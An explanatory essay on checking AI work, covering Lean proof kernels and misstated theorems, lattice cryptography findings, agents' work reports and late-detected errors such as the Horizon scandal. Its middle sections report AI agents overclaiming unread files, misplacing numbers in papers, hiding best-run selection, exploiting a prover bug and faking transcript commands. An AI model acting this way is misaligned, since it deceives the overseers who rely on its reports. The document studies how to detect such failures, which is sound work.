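Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. Better evidence for independent checkers came days later, when de Moura reported that one of them, nanoda, caught all the further mistakes that Lean's developers found in the kernel. OpenAI had helped them search it with an AI specialized in cybersecurity.

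Lean now comes with four extra checkers, according to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). One of them, con-leche, has been proved never to accept a contradiction, as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. Con-leche isn't completely independent of the official kernel, which checked that proof, but a false theorem would now have to get past several programs with different development histories. Mathematicians used con-leche to check the Riemann proof.

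An AI might look for such bugs if exploiting them were easier than solving the real problem. Breitner (2026), who developed con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* that he hasn't seen an agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone asked it to. But *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes at least three "proofs" from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that depended on a bug outside the kernel. Lean reported success even though the kernel had never checked them properly. The model may have produced them without intending to cheat, since training that rewards accepted proofs also rewards these.

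### Proving the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel can't tell whether a formal statement expresses what its author meant. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, because there are no negative natural numbers, so 3 − 5 = 0. Suppose a company wants to prove that its purchasing program never overspends, and someone writes:

```
theorem within_budget (budget spent : ℕ) :
    budget - spent ≥ 0 := Nat.zero_le _
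```

The statement `budget - spent ≥ 0` is true whatever the program spends, although it looks like a check that the money left over is never negative. If the budget is 3 and the program spends 5, Lean calculates 3 − 5 as 0, and 0 ≥ 0 is true. The one-line proof applies the fact that no natural number is below zero. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, but the company has learned nothing about its program. The statement should have been `spent ≤ budget`, which is false in this example. Proving that would require showing that the program never overspends.

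Other misstatements are easier to discover because they make the theorem false, and repeated failures to prove it may lead someone to recheck the statement. Fermat's Last Theorem is that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Xena gives a version that mistakenly allows zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, that version is false and nobody can prove it. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) shows that Anthropic's version requires all three numbers to be positive. When a misstatement instead makes a theorem too easy, the proof succeeds and the mistake is a silent error.

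The best estimate of how often this happens comes from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements. An audit of 100 of them found at least 14 that didn't match the intended mathematics:

| Effect of the misstatement | Statements |
|---|---|
| Changed the meaning slightly, but left a problem at least as hard | 7 |
| Made the statement impossible to prove | 4 |
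| Made the claim weaker than intended | 3 |

Only the last three could lead someone to mistake an easier result for the intended one. Reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics must approve every addition to the collection, yet errors remain, so even careful reading doesn't catch them all. The error rate for research mathematics alone could be higher, because half of the 100 were textbook results or simpler supporting statements.

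Errors also turn up in older problem collections that developers use to test AI provers. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh's *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) identifies 16 unprovable statements in a standard set of 488, along with others that simplify the original problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five collections and flagged 796 places where subtraction might stop at zero. Many of these warnings may be harmless, and the total counts several copies of the same collections, so it isn't an error rate. The researchers also describe one problem whose Lean version had contradictory assumptions, which let a prover derive any conclusion, and another that mistakenly had *m* ≠ 0 instead of *n* ≠ 0.

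AI can help find misstatements. In a test on 92 problems, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known mismatches, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so a person had to sort through them. An AI can also try to prove and disprove every statement. *Formal Conjectures* reports doing this regularly, and most of the proofs and disproofs the AI finds reveal misstatements.

How hard it is for a person to check a statement depends mostly on its definitions. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes a few lines, so a mathematician can read that statement instead of 13 million lines of proof. But an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them.

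Readers also need to know which theorem the code proves. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but someone who heard that a paper "comes with Lean code" might assume that it does.

A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The mismatch doesn't undermine the theorem, because OpenAI proved a formal statement that *Formal Conjectures* had already published, with only technical changes. But passing the kernel's check doesn't guarantee that the written argument is correct.

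### What the lattice results mean for encryption

The lattice theorem is true, but people still had to decide whether it endangers the encryption they use. Anthropic shared the results with several cryptographers two weeks before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that using the attack against two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from feasible. The attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the weakest versions of these standards.

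This is compatible with the theorem, which describes how the work grows as problems get larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old attack takes 2^(*n*/2) steps and a new one takes 2^(20(log₂ *n*)²), where *n* is the size of the problem:

| Size *n* | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ steps | 2¹²⁸⁰ steps |
| 16,384 | 2⁸¹⁹² steps | 2³⁹²⁰ steps |

The new attack succeeds easily on large problems but fails on small ones. In the real standards, the relevant size is fixed at 256, and the stronger versions gain security another way.

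No theorem settles whether someone will find a better attack. The cryptographers expect improved attacks soon and don't know whether these will threaten the standards. They advised organizations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can support and build systems that let them quickly replace one method with another. On December 3, the US standards agency, NIST, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced weaknesses in current internet cryptography that are unrelated to these papers.

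The new algorithm for finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero is also correct but of little practical use. If we ignore constant factors, it would halve the work only for a list of about 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers. It matters because it shows that two assumptions were false.

### Other work that people can specify exactly

Parts of software and hardware suit this method because people can state exactly what those parts should do. For example, a multiplication circuit should produce the right product for every pair of inputs it accepts. When Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, he also used a tool to prove that the translation followed the same checking algorithm as the original.

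Specifications can still be wrong. If a specification requires only that a sorting program's output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the engineers who verified seL4, the core of an operating system, had to revise their specification extensively before it described the behavior they wanted.

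A specification might have helped the programmers who checked a coding agent's work in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. In the conflicts task, the agent merged back-to-back classes into one. If the specification had said that two classes conflict only if some moment falls within both, no one could have proved that code correct. But in the billing task, someone who didn't think to test a refund might also have left refunds out of the specification.

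Nobody can write such a specification for good legal advice or a sound judgment about whether an AI is safe. When a program's task can be specified exactly, a proof still depends on assumptions about the world outside the program. Even if engineers had proved that the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot always steered correctly from the position it received, the ship would still have run aground, because that position was wrong.

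## AI agents' reports on their own work

No kernel can check most of the work that people give to AI agents, and few people would watch an agent for as long as it works. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), agents took about 14 hours on average to write a research paper. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how software developers hand an agent a task, leave, and come back to a closing report. They use the report to decide what to accept and what to inspect. Any agent that continues the work later also relies on the first agent's account. Reading the full record instead would use up much of the time saved by delegating.

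The principal needs the agent's report to be accurate. An agent overclaims when it reports work that its own record shows it did not do, and current agents do this often. Herd's plan includes telling the AI to be truthful, which should prevent overclaiming if the AI obeys.

### Claiming to have read the files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called OverclaimBench. An agent receives a folder of files and has to write a one-page brief about them. The files contain planted defects that a careful reviewer should report.

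| Task | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Review the security of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Review the security of a company's cloud infrastructure | 100 | 1 |
| Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | 4 |
| Check a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Plan a software team's next few weeks of work | 519 | 3 |

Each folder was small enough for every leading model in the test to read at once. The agent was asked to say how it had scoped its review, and nothing in the instructions encouraged cheating. Twelve models did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, so there were 1,140 runs in total.

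| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects it failed to report |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened but claimed a full review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, they either claimed a full review or didn't disclose that it was incomplete. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading. The share of these runs with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, and it was no lower for more capable models from the same developer.

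In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. Other reports were misleading even though they contained no false statements. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had never opened 85 of them. Claude Opus 5 once reported that it had read 74 of the proofs line by line and called the unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you", so someone reading that report would know to ask it to read the rest.

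The researchers counted a file as opened if a command had returned at least one line unique to that file to the agent or any helper it used. Seeing the file's name wasn't enough. Of the runs in which agents opened every file, 18% covered less than half of the text, so a stricter test would have counted more reviews as incomplete.

A good reviewer may search for likely problems instead of opening every file, so the test checks whether the agent said so when it skipped files. Software identified which files the agent had opened, and an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, read the agent's report and decided whether it claimed full coverage, admitted a gap or did neither. The researchers had the judge repeat each of these 774 decisions eight times, and it gave the same answer every time in 91% of cases. That consistency doesn't show that the judge was right, though the question it had to answer was fairly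 simple.

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file, though this comparison mixes tasks of different difficulty. Agents that admitted a gap missed defects most often, partly because many of them were working on the proof task, where the defects were hard to find. But unread files also mattered. Agents reported 83% of the defects when they had seen all the relevant lines, and 2% when they hadn't.

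These rates apply to long, tedious reviews, not to everything agents do. The study used only five tasks, which the researchers developed mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. They used large folders partly because agents didn't reliably overclaim about simpler ones.

### Why agents overclaim

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards the appearance of finished work. If a grader sees only the report, an agent that admits to leaving half the files unread may score lower than one that claims to have read them all. Wen's team measured a similar effect when people rated a model's answers, but the OverclaimBench experiment didn't test whether rewarding the appearance of finished work causes agents to overclaim. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so short that agents always finished them and never learned to distinguish finishing from saying they had finished.

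OpenAI blamed its graders for false claims that an earlier model, o3, made about its own actions. The company responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The three later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports on 94% of the reviews they left incomplete. They might have done worse without that training, but it didn't solve the problem.

Developers now check their own models for overclaiming and describe it in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false claims that a task is complete. Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on claims from its subagents (agents it has given part of the work) without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the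 misaligned behaviors seen in coding work.

The researchers also tested whether subagents would remedy the problem, since an agent that divides up the reading can cover more of it. In 1,200 further runs of six models, they required subagents in half of the runs and prohibited them in the rest.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 600 | 600 |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
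| Incomplete reviews in which the agent admitted the gap | 66 | 12 |
| Misleading reports | 276 | 183 |
| Planted defects reported | 50% | 70% |

With subagents, an incomplete review was less likely to come with a warning. But far fewer reviews were incomplete, so the number of misleading reports still fell by a third. A principal would be better off with subagents, as long as the principal didn't assume that a review without a warning was complete.

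### Reports from everyday programming

Yang and colleagues studied ordinary work, using conversations with coding agents that developers had agreed to share publicly. They picked sessions at random, took one report from each and compared its claims with the record of what the agent had done. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the record contradicted or didn't support, and 100 contained at least two. This category is broader than overclaiming because it includes wrong explanations of real work.

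The researchers examined 339 claims from other conversations to see what kinds of claim go wrong. In each case, a user had objected and the agent had then admitted the problem. Some claims fell into more than one category.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69% | An agent said a search would now show all serious findings, but the search page still asked for only 100 |
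| Misreported observations | 13% | An agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12% | An agent presented one possible cause of missing sound as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8% | An agent called a new release healthy because of a check on the old one |

In another case, a user complained that a program couldn't find certain tables in its database. The agent added commands to create the tables when the program started, and reported that this ensured they would exist. The user restarted the program and got the same errors. The agent then found that its routine discarded every block of database commands because each block began with a comment. The agent had changed the code, but it hadn't confirmed that the change worked before reporting it.

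The user noticed this error because the program failed again right away. An error with a less obvious consequence would have been less likely to enter the collection, so the table may undercount the kinds of false claim that users rarely notice. After objecting, users needed an average of 4.3 messages to resolve the problem.

### Research papers written by agents

False reports could do more harm in research, where other people build on the results. Scientists working with Lee and colleagues, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers. Nine agents each carried out all 15 and wrote up each one, producing 135 papers. An AI judge checked every paper against a list of integrity conditions, such as that the reported numbers match the logs. A paper failed if it violated any condition, and 114 failed.

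The text didn't match the code in 90 papers, reported numbers contradicted the evidence in 85, and the agent claimed to have done work it hadn't in 68. Newer models did much better. The judge found false claims of completed work in one of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers and two of Claude Opus 5.5's, but in nine to twelve papers from each of the six weakest agents.

The judge was GPT-6 Astra itself, which might have favored its own papers. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers again. Claude passed 12 of them and GPT-6 Astra had passed six, so the exact pass rates are doubtful. But both judges ranked the developers' agents in the same order, so OpenAI's agents don't seem to have done better only because an OpenAI model judged them.

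Lee and colleagues call the failing papers dishonest. To check whether the agents had made up their numbers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 211 reported results in 18 papers and found 53 that the agents' files didn't support. Of these, 47 were real numbers from the wrong experiment, measure or run, and the other six had no suitable source there. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are real but misplaced. For example, one agent reported a result for its own method that came from the method it was trying to beat. Another reported that a technique made a quantum computation 1.57 times larger, when the 1.57 in its files was a time in seconds.

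When an agent reports a real number in the wrong place, a principal who searches the files for that number will usually find it and feel reassured. But these errors aren't always accidental. Careless errors should make an agent's results look worse about as often as better, so it would be useful to know whether most of these errors made the results look better.

Agents' omissions look less innocent in a test by the group Epoch AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent an AI training method as good as one in a recent paper that the agents had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the agents made many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. The agents' transcripts show that they knew they were doing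 this.

Reporting only the best run can make a new method that has no effect look like an improvement. Suppose repeated runs differ by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will then score about 1.5 points above the average. Every number in the report could be real and correctly labeled, but the reader would need to know about the other nine runs to interpret the result.

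More caveats won't necessarily fix this. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), human experts reviewed two papers by agents and rejected both. One reviewer complained that heavy hedging often obscured what the agent had done and found.

### How much a report adds to detection

Suppose that an agent's report reveals a share *r* of the errors in its work, and that the principal's spot checks catch a share *s* of the rest. The detection rate is then

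*d* = *r* + (1 − *r*)*s*.

If *r* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.1, the report reveals 20 of every 100 errors. Spot checks catch 8 of the other 80, so the principal notices 28 in total and *d* is 0.28. The other 72 would remain even if the agent carried out every correction perfectly.

OverclaimBench suggests that 0.2 is a reasonable value for *r* in a long review. Agents failed to report 1,702 planted defects across all the runs, and 367 (22%) were in reviews where the agent admitted leaving files unopened. This count is generous, because the principal learns from the admission that something may be missing but not what it is.

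A confident report may reduce *s*, a danger the formula doesn't show. Suppose a principal without a report would check the work carefully and catch 40% of the errors. If a report reveals 20% of the errors, the principal needs to catch at least 25% of the rest to do as well, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. If the report is so reassuring that the principal catches only 10% of the rest, the detection rate is 28%, lower than it would have been without the report.

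The spot checks should also cover work the agent reports as finished. In a review of 240 proofs, for example, the principal could pick a few at random and ask for a specific detail from each. If the agent had opened only one proof, it would struggle to answer without going back to the files, and the principal could see in the record if it went back.

### Dishonest reports and honest mistakes

An agent can give a false report by mistake. In one of the projects that Lee and colleagues examined, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four kinds of formula at two sizes each, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments included them at only one size. It then wrote another program to check whether everything had run, and took the list of experiments from the launch program instead of the original plan. The check therefore reported that 41 of 41 experiments were complete, although four planned experiments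 had never run. The agent kept relying on this check in later reviews.

This is a silent error, and telling the agent to be honest wouldn't have revealed it. It is also typical of how agents check their own work. The researchers read the records behind 64 of the papers and found that in 58, the agent relied on checks that were too weak or accepted results despite evidence against them.

The agents in Epoch AI's test knew about the selection they failed to disclose properly, so dishonesty is a better explanation there. Most cases are harder to classify. Smyth and colleagues deliberately don't infer intent. Their test shows that a claim conflicts with the agent's own record, but an agent can overlook a fact in its record.

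One of their examples seems to combine both problems. They gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked it to sign the proof off. In some runs, the model restated the step in its correct form and approved it, perhaps because it recognized a familiar argument and didn't read the step as written. That error could be an honest mistake, but the model also reported that it had checked the proof line by line and found a justification for every step, although the faulty step had none.

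For the principal, the distinction matters because training an agent to admit what it knows helps only with dishonest reports.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to admit when they haven't followed instructions. After a model gives its answer, it is asked to write a confession that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate AI judge rewards the confession for honesty alone. A model that cheated on the task keeps whatever reward it got for the answer and can earn more by admitting that it cheated.

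Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare rewarding a model for honest confessions to an anonymous tip line where culprits can collect the reward for reporting themselves. A dishonest confession might fool the judge, but they argue that honesty should usually earn more reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating earns more on average. If a false confession would also trick its judge half the time, a truthful one earns more as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. That should be easy, because the model can point to where it cheated.

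One experiment supports the argument. The researchers asked a model for letters whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and had them scored by a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge increasingly accepted them. An equally weak judge scored the model's confessions, but these became more honest, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

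Across tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of its answers. The share of violations that went unconfessed is higher, because the 4.4% is a share of all answers, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. The unconfessed share would be about 9% if the model broke its instructions in half of its answers, and 44% if it did so in a tenth of them.

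When confessions failed, the model had usually misunderstood an ambiguous instruction or hadn't realized that it had made a mistake. Barak and colleagues also point out that a model may truthfully answer the questions it is asked but never mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Wentworth's story of the fusion generator illustrates the same weakness.

It isn't clear that the training made the model more honest. An Anthropic researcher who has worked on similar methods argues that it may only have made the confessions more thorough. The model, GPT-5 Thinking, already confessed well before the training, and when OpenAI's researchers looked at its earlier failures, they found no deliberate omissions there either. They replied that trying harder to find the truth is close to being more honest for most purposes, which seems right from the principal's point of view. But a test on a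 model that would otherwise lie in its confessions would be more informative.

Anthropic researchers trained models to report their own lies, and the average honesty rate rose from 27% to 52% in five situations unlike those in training. In three of the five, the models had learned to lie on purpose. Giving a model a special section for honest statements, as OpenAI did, worked no better than training it to be honest in general.

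Confessions can also be false. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that when the model Llama 3.3 was asked about habits it hadn't been trained to have, such as inventing citations, it confessed to them in 17.5% to 20% of its answers. Two other models did so in at most 2.5%.

Asking a model how it generally behaves is even less useful than asking for a confession, which concerns a particular answer that the model can look back at. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' direct descriptions of their own behavior had almost no correlation with what they did (0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match), and that models understated how often they behaved harmfully.

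### Comparing reports with the record

Another approach doesn't depend on the agent's candor. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the claims in a report and compare each with the record of the agent's work. They tested it on 2,356 claims that people had already labeled, and compared it with the same model when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. The published rates imply roughly these numbers:

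| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged, out of 483 | 420 (87%) | 288 (60%) |
| Accurate claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,873 | 42 (2%) | 78 (4%) |

In one case, an agent reported that a list had "infinite scroll", meaning that more items load as the user scrolls down. FaithDetector flagged this as wrong because the user had to click a button to load more. FaithDetector was also sometimes too strict. For example, an agent installed some software and reported that this had created a certain file, as it normally does. FaithDetector flagged the report because the agent hadn't confirmed that the file existed.

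Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a non-AI checker for numbers in research papers. It looks for the reported number in the agent's files, then tests whether the surrounding words match those in the paper. To guard against coincidence, it also tries slightly different numbers and requires the reported one to match better. It approved 85 of the 211 results, and people agreed with 78 of those approvals. But most of the results it didn't approve were also fine, so a missing approval is only a reason to look further. An AI model doing the same job recognized more of the correct numbers but accepted 19 of the 47 misplaced ones.

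A log comparison of this kind would add another term to the formula. If it reveals a share *q* of the errors that the report leaves hidden, the detection rate becomes

*d* = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)(1 − *s*).

With *r* at 0.2, *s* at 0.1 and *q* at, say, 0.3, the detection rate rises from 28% to about 50%. FaithDetector's 87% would be far too high a value for *q*, because it is a share of false claims in reports, not of errors in the work. If the supplied tests miss a defect, as they did for the programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, an agent can accurately report that its faulty code passed them all.

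The method also needs a record that the agent can't alter. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Some of them expected a grader to read their transcripts and experimented with tampering. Smyth and colleagues report that the evaluator METR later found clear evidence of faked commands or results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

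## Errors found late: CT overdoses, the Post Office's accounts and a degraded AI model

The harm done by an error that gets past every check depends on how long the error takes to come to light. James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents in medicine and industry, separated active errors from latent conditions. An active error is a mistake by someone in direct contact with a patient or machine, such as a nurse giving the wrong drug, and it usually has immediate effects. A latent condition is a weakness that designers, managers or writers of procedures have built into a system. It can go unnoticed for years until an active error or an unusual event exposes it, and some software flaws have stayed hidden for decades. The *Royal Majesty*'s position alarm had a latent condition because it compared two estimates from the same source, and a loose cable exposed this weakness.

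Reason (2000), in *Human error*, argues against simply blaming accidents on forgetful or careless individuals. He recommends changing working conditions and building defenses against errors. He also thinks organizations can find latent conditions before they do harm, whereas specific active errors are hard to foresee. In the cases that follow, the organization in charge acted only after its patients, branch managers or customers had noticed something wrong.

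### The arithmetic of delay

An error that does harm at a steady rate of *h* per day for *T* days does *h·T* harm in total. If the chance that someone notices it is the same each day, *p*, then the chance that it is first noticed on day *t* is (1 − *p*)^(*t* − 1) × *p*, and the average delay is 1/*p* days. The expected harm before anyone notices is therefore about *h*/*p*.

For example, if an error costs $100 a day and *p* is 1%, the average delay is 100 days and the average cost is $10,000. Half of such errors are found within 69 days. About 5% last more than 300 days, and these account for about a fifth of the total cost.

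The detection rate now depends on the deadline. With *p* at 1%, people notice 26% of these errors within 30 days and 97% within a year. The higher rate is useful to a principal who can wait a year, but it helps little if the harm is permanent.

An AI's obedience affects only the time between a new instruction and the repair. If that time is ten days, the error lasts 110 days on average. A more obedient AI that needs one day would shorten the error by nine days, while doubling *p* would shorten it by 50.

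Serious errors are usually easier to notice, but this may not reduce the total harm. If one error does ten times as much harm per day as another and is also ten times as likely to be noticed, the total harm, *h*/*p*, is the same for both.

The formula assumes that *p* is constant. In practice, *p* may fall as people get used to an error, or rise as the number of victims grows.

### Overdoses at Cedars-Sinai

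Doctors use CT brain perfusion scans, which follow blood through the brain with X-rays, to diagnose strokes. Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles, had developed its own protocol (a stored group of scanner settings) for these scans. When the overdoses became public, Diagnostic Imaging named that protocol as the most likely cause. The hospital said staff had misunderstood a default setting that the machine applied, according to Health Imaging's *Cedars-Sinai explains CT perfusion radiation overexposure*.

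From about February 2008 to August 2009, 206 patients received roughly eight times the expected radiation during CT brain perfusion scans. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had expected a dose to the head of at most 0.5 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation), but patients received 3 to 4 gray, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues radiation alert after CT brain perfusion overexposure*.

The scanner may not have been faulty. In its *Safety Investigation of CT Brain Perfusion Scans* (2010), the FDA found that scanners used according to the manufacturers' specifications did not cause overexposure. It also warned that automatic exposure control, a feature meant to reduce radiation, can cause an overdose if operators switch it on without reviewing the default values of its associated settings.

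A CT scanner's control panel displays a dose figure, so staff could have noticed the error at any scan. If each scan had given them an independent 2% chance of recognizing the figure as wrong, the chance of 206 scans passing without anyone doing so would have been 0.98²⁰⁶, or about 1.6%. Either the chance per scan was lower than 2%, or the scans weren't independent. They probably weren't independent, because the same staff would have seen similar figures each time, and a wrong figure seen every day can come to look normal.

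In August 2009 a patient told the hospital about patchy hair loss. Hair loss isn't a common effect of the scan, so the hospital suspended these scans while it investigated the equipment and the protocol. The error affected about 11 patients a month, so finding it after one month would have spared about 195 people.

A hospital spokesman said that about 40% of the patients had lost patches of hair, which would be around 80 people. Radiation takes a couple of weeks to cause hair loss, and by then many stroke patients have gone home. The staff who might have connected the hair loss with a scan didn't see it, and the patients had little reason to make the connection themselves.

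The overdose was also only just large enough to cause temporary hair loss, which usually begins at about 3 gray. If the settings had delivered 2 gray, four times the expected dose, most patients would have kept their hair and the error might have continued for years. The FDA warned that an overdose too small to cause obvious injury may go undetected while still raising the risk of cancer. Like the damage from leaded gasoline, such cancers would appear too late and have too many other possible causes for anyone to trace them to their source.

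Finding the error at one hospital helped people find it at others. In its first notice, quoted in The Gray Sheet's *FDA investigates CT scan radiation overexposure risk*, the FDA said the problem might not be limited to one hospital and asked others to review their protocols. By October 2010 the agency knew of about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals.

The FDA then told operators to check the displayed dose before every scan and suggested that hospitals set an alert level, above which specialists would review the settings. It also asked manufacturers for software checks to prevent unreasonably high doses. The alert level is probably the more useful advice for operators, because they can compare the displayed dose with a fixed number instead of with doses from earlier scans.

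### The Post Office's false shortfalls

Britain's Post Office relies on subpostmasters, self-employed people who run local branches. In 1999 it began introducing Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu built and maintained. If a branch held less cash than Horizon recorded, the Post Office usually expected the subpostmaster to pay the difference.

Some of these shortfalls were false. Alan Bates, who ran a branch in Wales, was reporting unexplained shortfalls by 2000. He refused to pay, and the Post Office ended his contract in 2003. Other subpostmasters paid, often from savings, and some suspected themselves or their staff. They could see that the figures didn't match the cash, but they lacked the technical records that might have explained why.

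The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists Horizon's faults and the years in which branches experienced them. One, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, lasted from 2000 to 2006 and could make Horizon count the same transfer twice. In February 2006 a Fujitsu engineer told colleagues that the problem had existed for years and affected several branches most weeks.

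Another fault lasted from 2010 to 2015. It was discovered after a subpostmaster from Dalmellington, in Scotland, tried to record a transfer of £8,000 in cash to a part-time branch. The screen didn't clear, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded four transfers totalling £32,000, which left a false shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu then found 112 duplicate transfers at 88 branches over that period. Staff had corrected most of them at the time without anyone tracing the cause, and each correction removed a cue that might have led someone to the fault.

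### Why noticing wasn't enough

A subpostmaster who blamed Horizon could have been wrong, because branches also lose money through theft and carelessness, and a thief would have reason to blame the computer. Most branch accounts balanced, which made Horizon look trustworthy.

A system can be very reliable overall and still be wrong in many of the disputed cases. Suppose it produces a million branch accounts, of which 100 show a false shortfall and 200 show a real loss that nobody can explain. Then 99.99% of the accounts have no false shortfall, but a third of the unexplained shortfalls are false. The Post Office needed to know that second proportion to judge a subpostmaster's complaint.

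Many subpostmasters also recall the Post Office's helpline telling them that nobody else had reported such problems. One report of an unexplained shortfall is weak evidence of a computer error. Hundreds of similar reports from people who have never met are much stronger evidence, but only someone who saw the reports together could recognise this.

Acceptance therefore needs its own place in the formula for uncorrected errors. Let *c*, the chance that noticing an error leads to a fix, be the product of two factors: *a*, the chance that whoever can order a correction accepts the report, and *g*, the chance that the correction then succeeds. The errors that remain are

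*e*(1 − *d·a·g*).

If subpostmasters notice 90% of false shortfalls, the Post Office accepts 10% of their reports and every accepted report leads to a fix, only 9 of every 100 errors get corrected. Fujitsu could change Horizon, and the software did nothing to prevent correction, but the Post Office's disbelief was enough to keep *c* low.

The law made it easier to disbelieve subpostmasters. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, and a subpostmaster on trial would have had to find that evidence in records held by the Post Office and Fujitsu. Around 1,000 people, more than one a week, were wrongfully prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

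Bates and 554 other subpostmasters eventually sued. The parties agreed that the court should decide how Horizon worked and how reliable it was (*Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*, 2019). According to the High Court, the Post Office asked the judge to step aside during the trial. He stayed, and in December 2019 he ruled that Horizon had contained many bugs that could cause false shortfalls and that its original version had not been remotely robust.

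It remains unclear how much of the delay came from honest belief in the records. The public inquiry's first volume, published in July 2025, concluded that Post Office managers should have known Horizon could be wrong but maintained that it was accurate. The Post Office's chair admitted that it "did not listen to postmasters" (Post Office, 2025). Five more volumes will give the inquiry's detailed account of events since Horizon's creation, but in July 2026 its chairman wrote that they were still some months from publication (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). If managers knew about the faults and hid them, better detection inside the Post Office would have achieved little.

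### Three bugs in Claude

In August and early September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic described the bugs in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025).

| Bug | Began | Corrected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | August 5 | September 4, with the last changes by September 18 | Sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs |
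| Corrupted output | August 25 | September 2 | Occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or errors into code |
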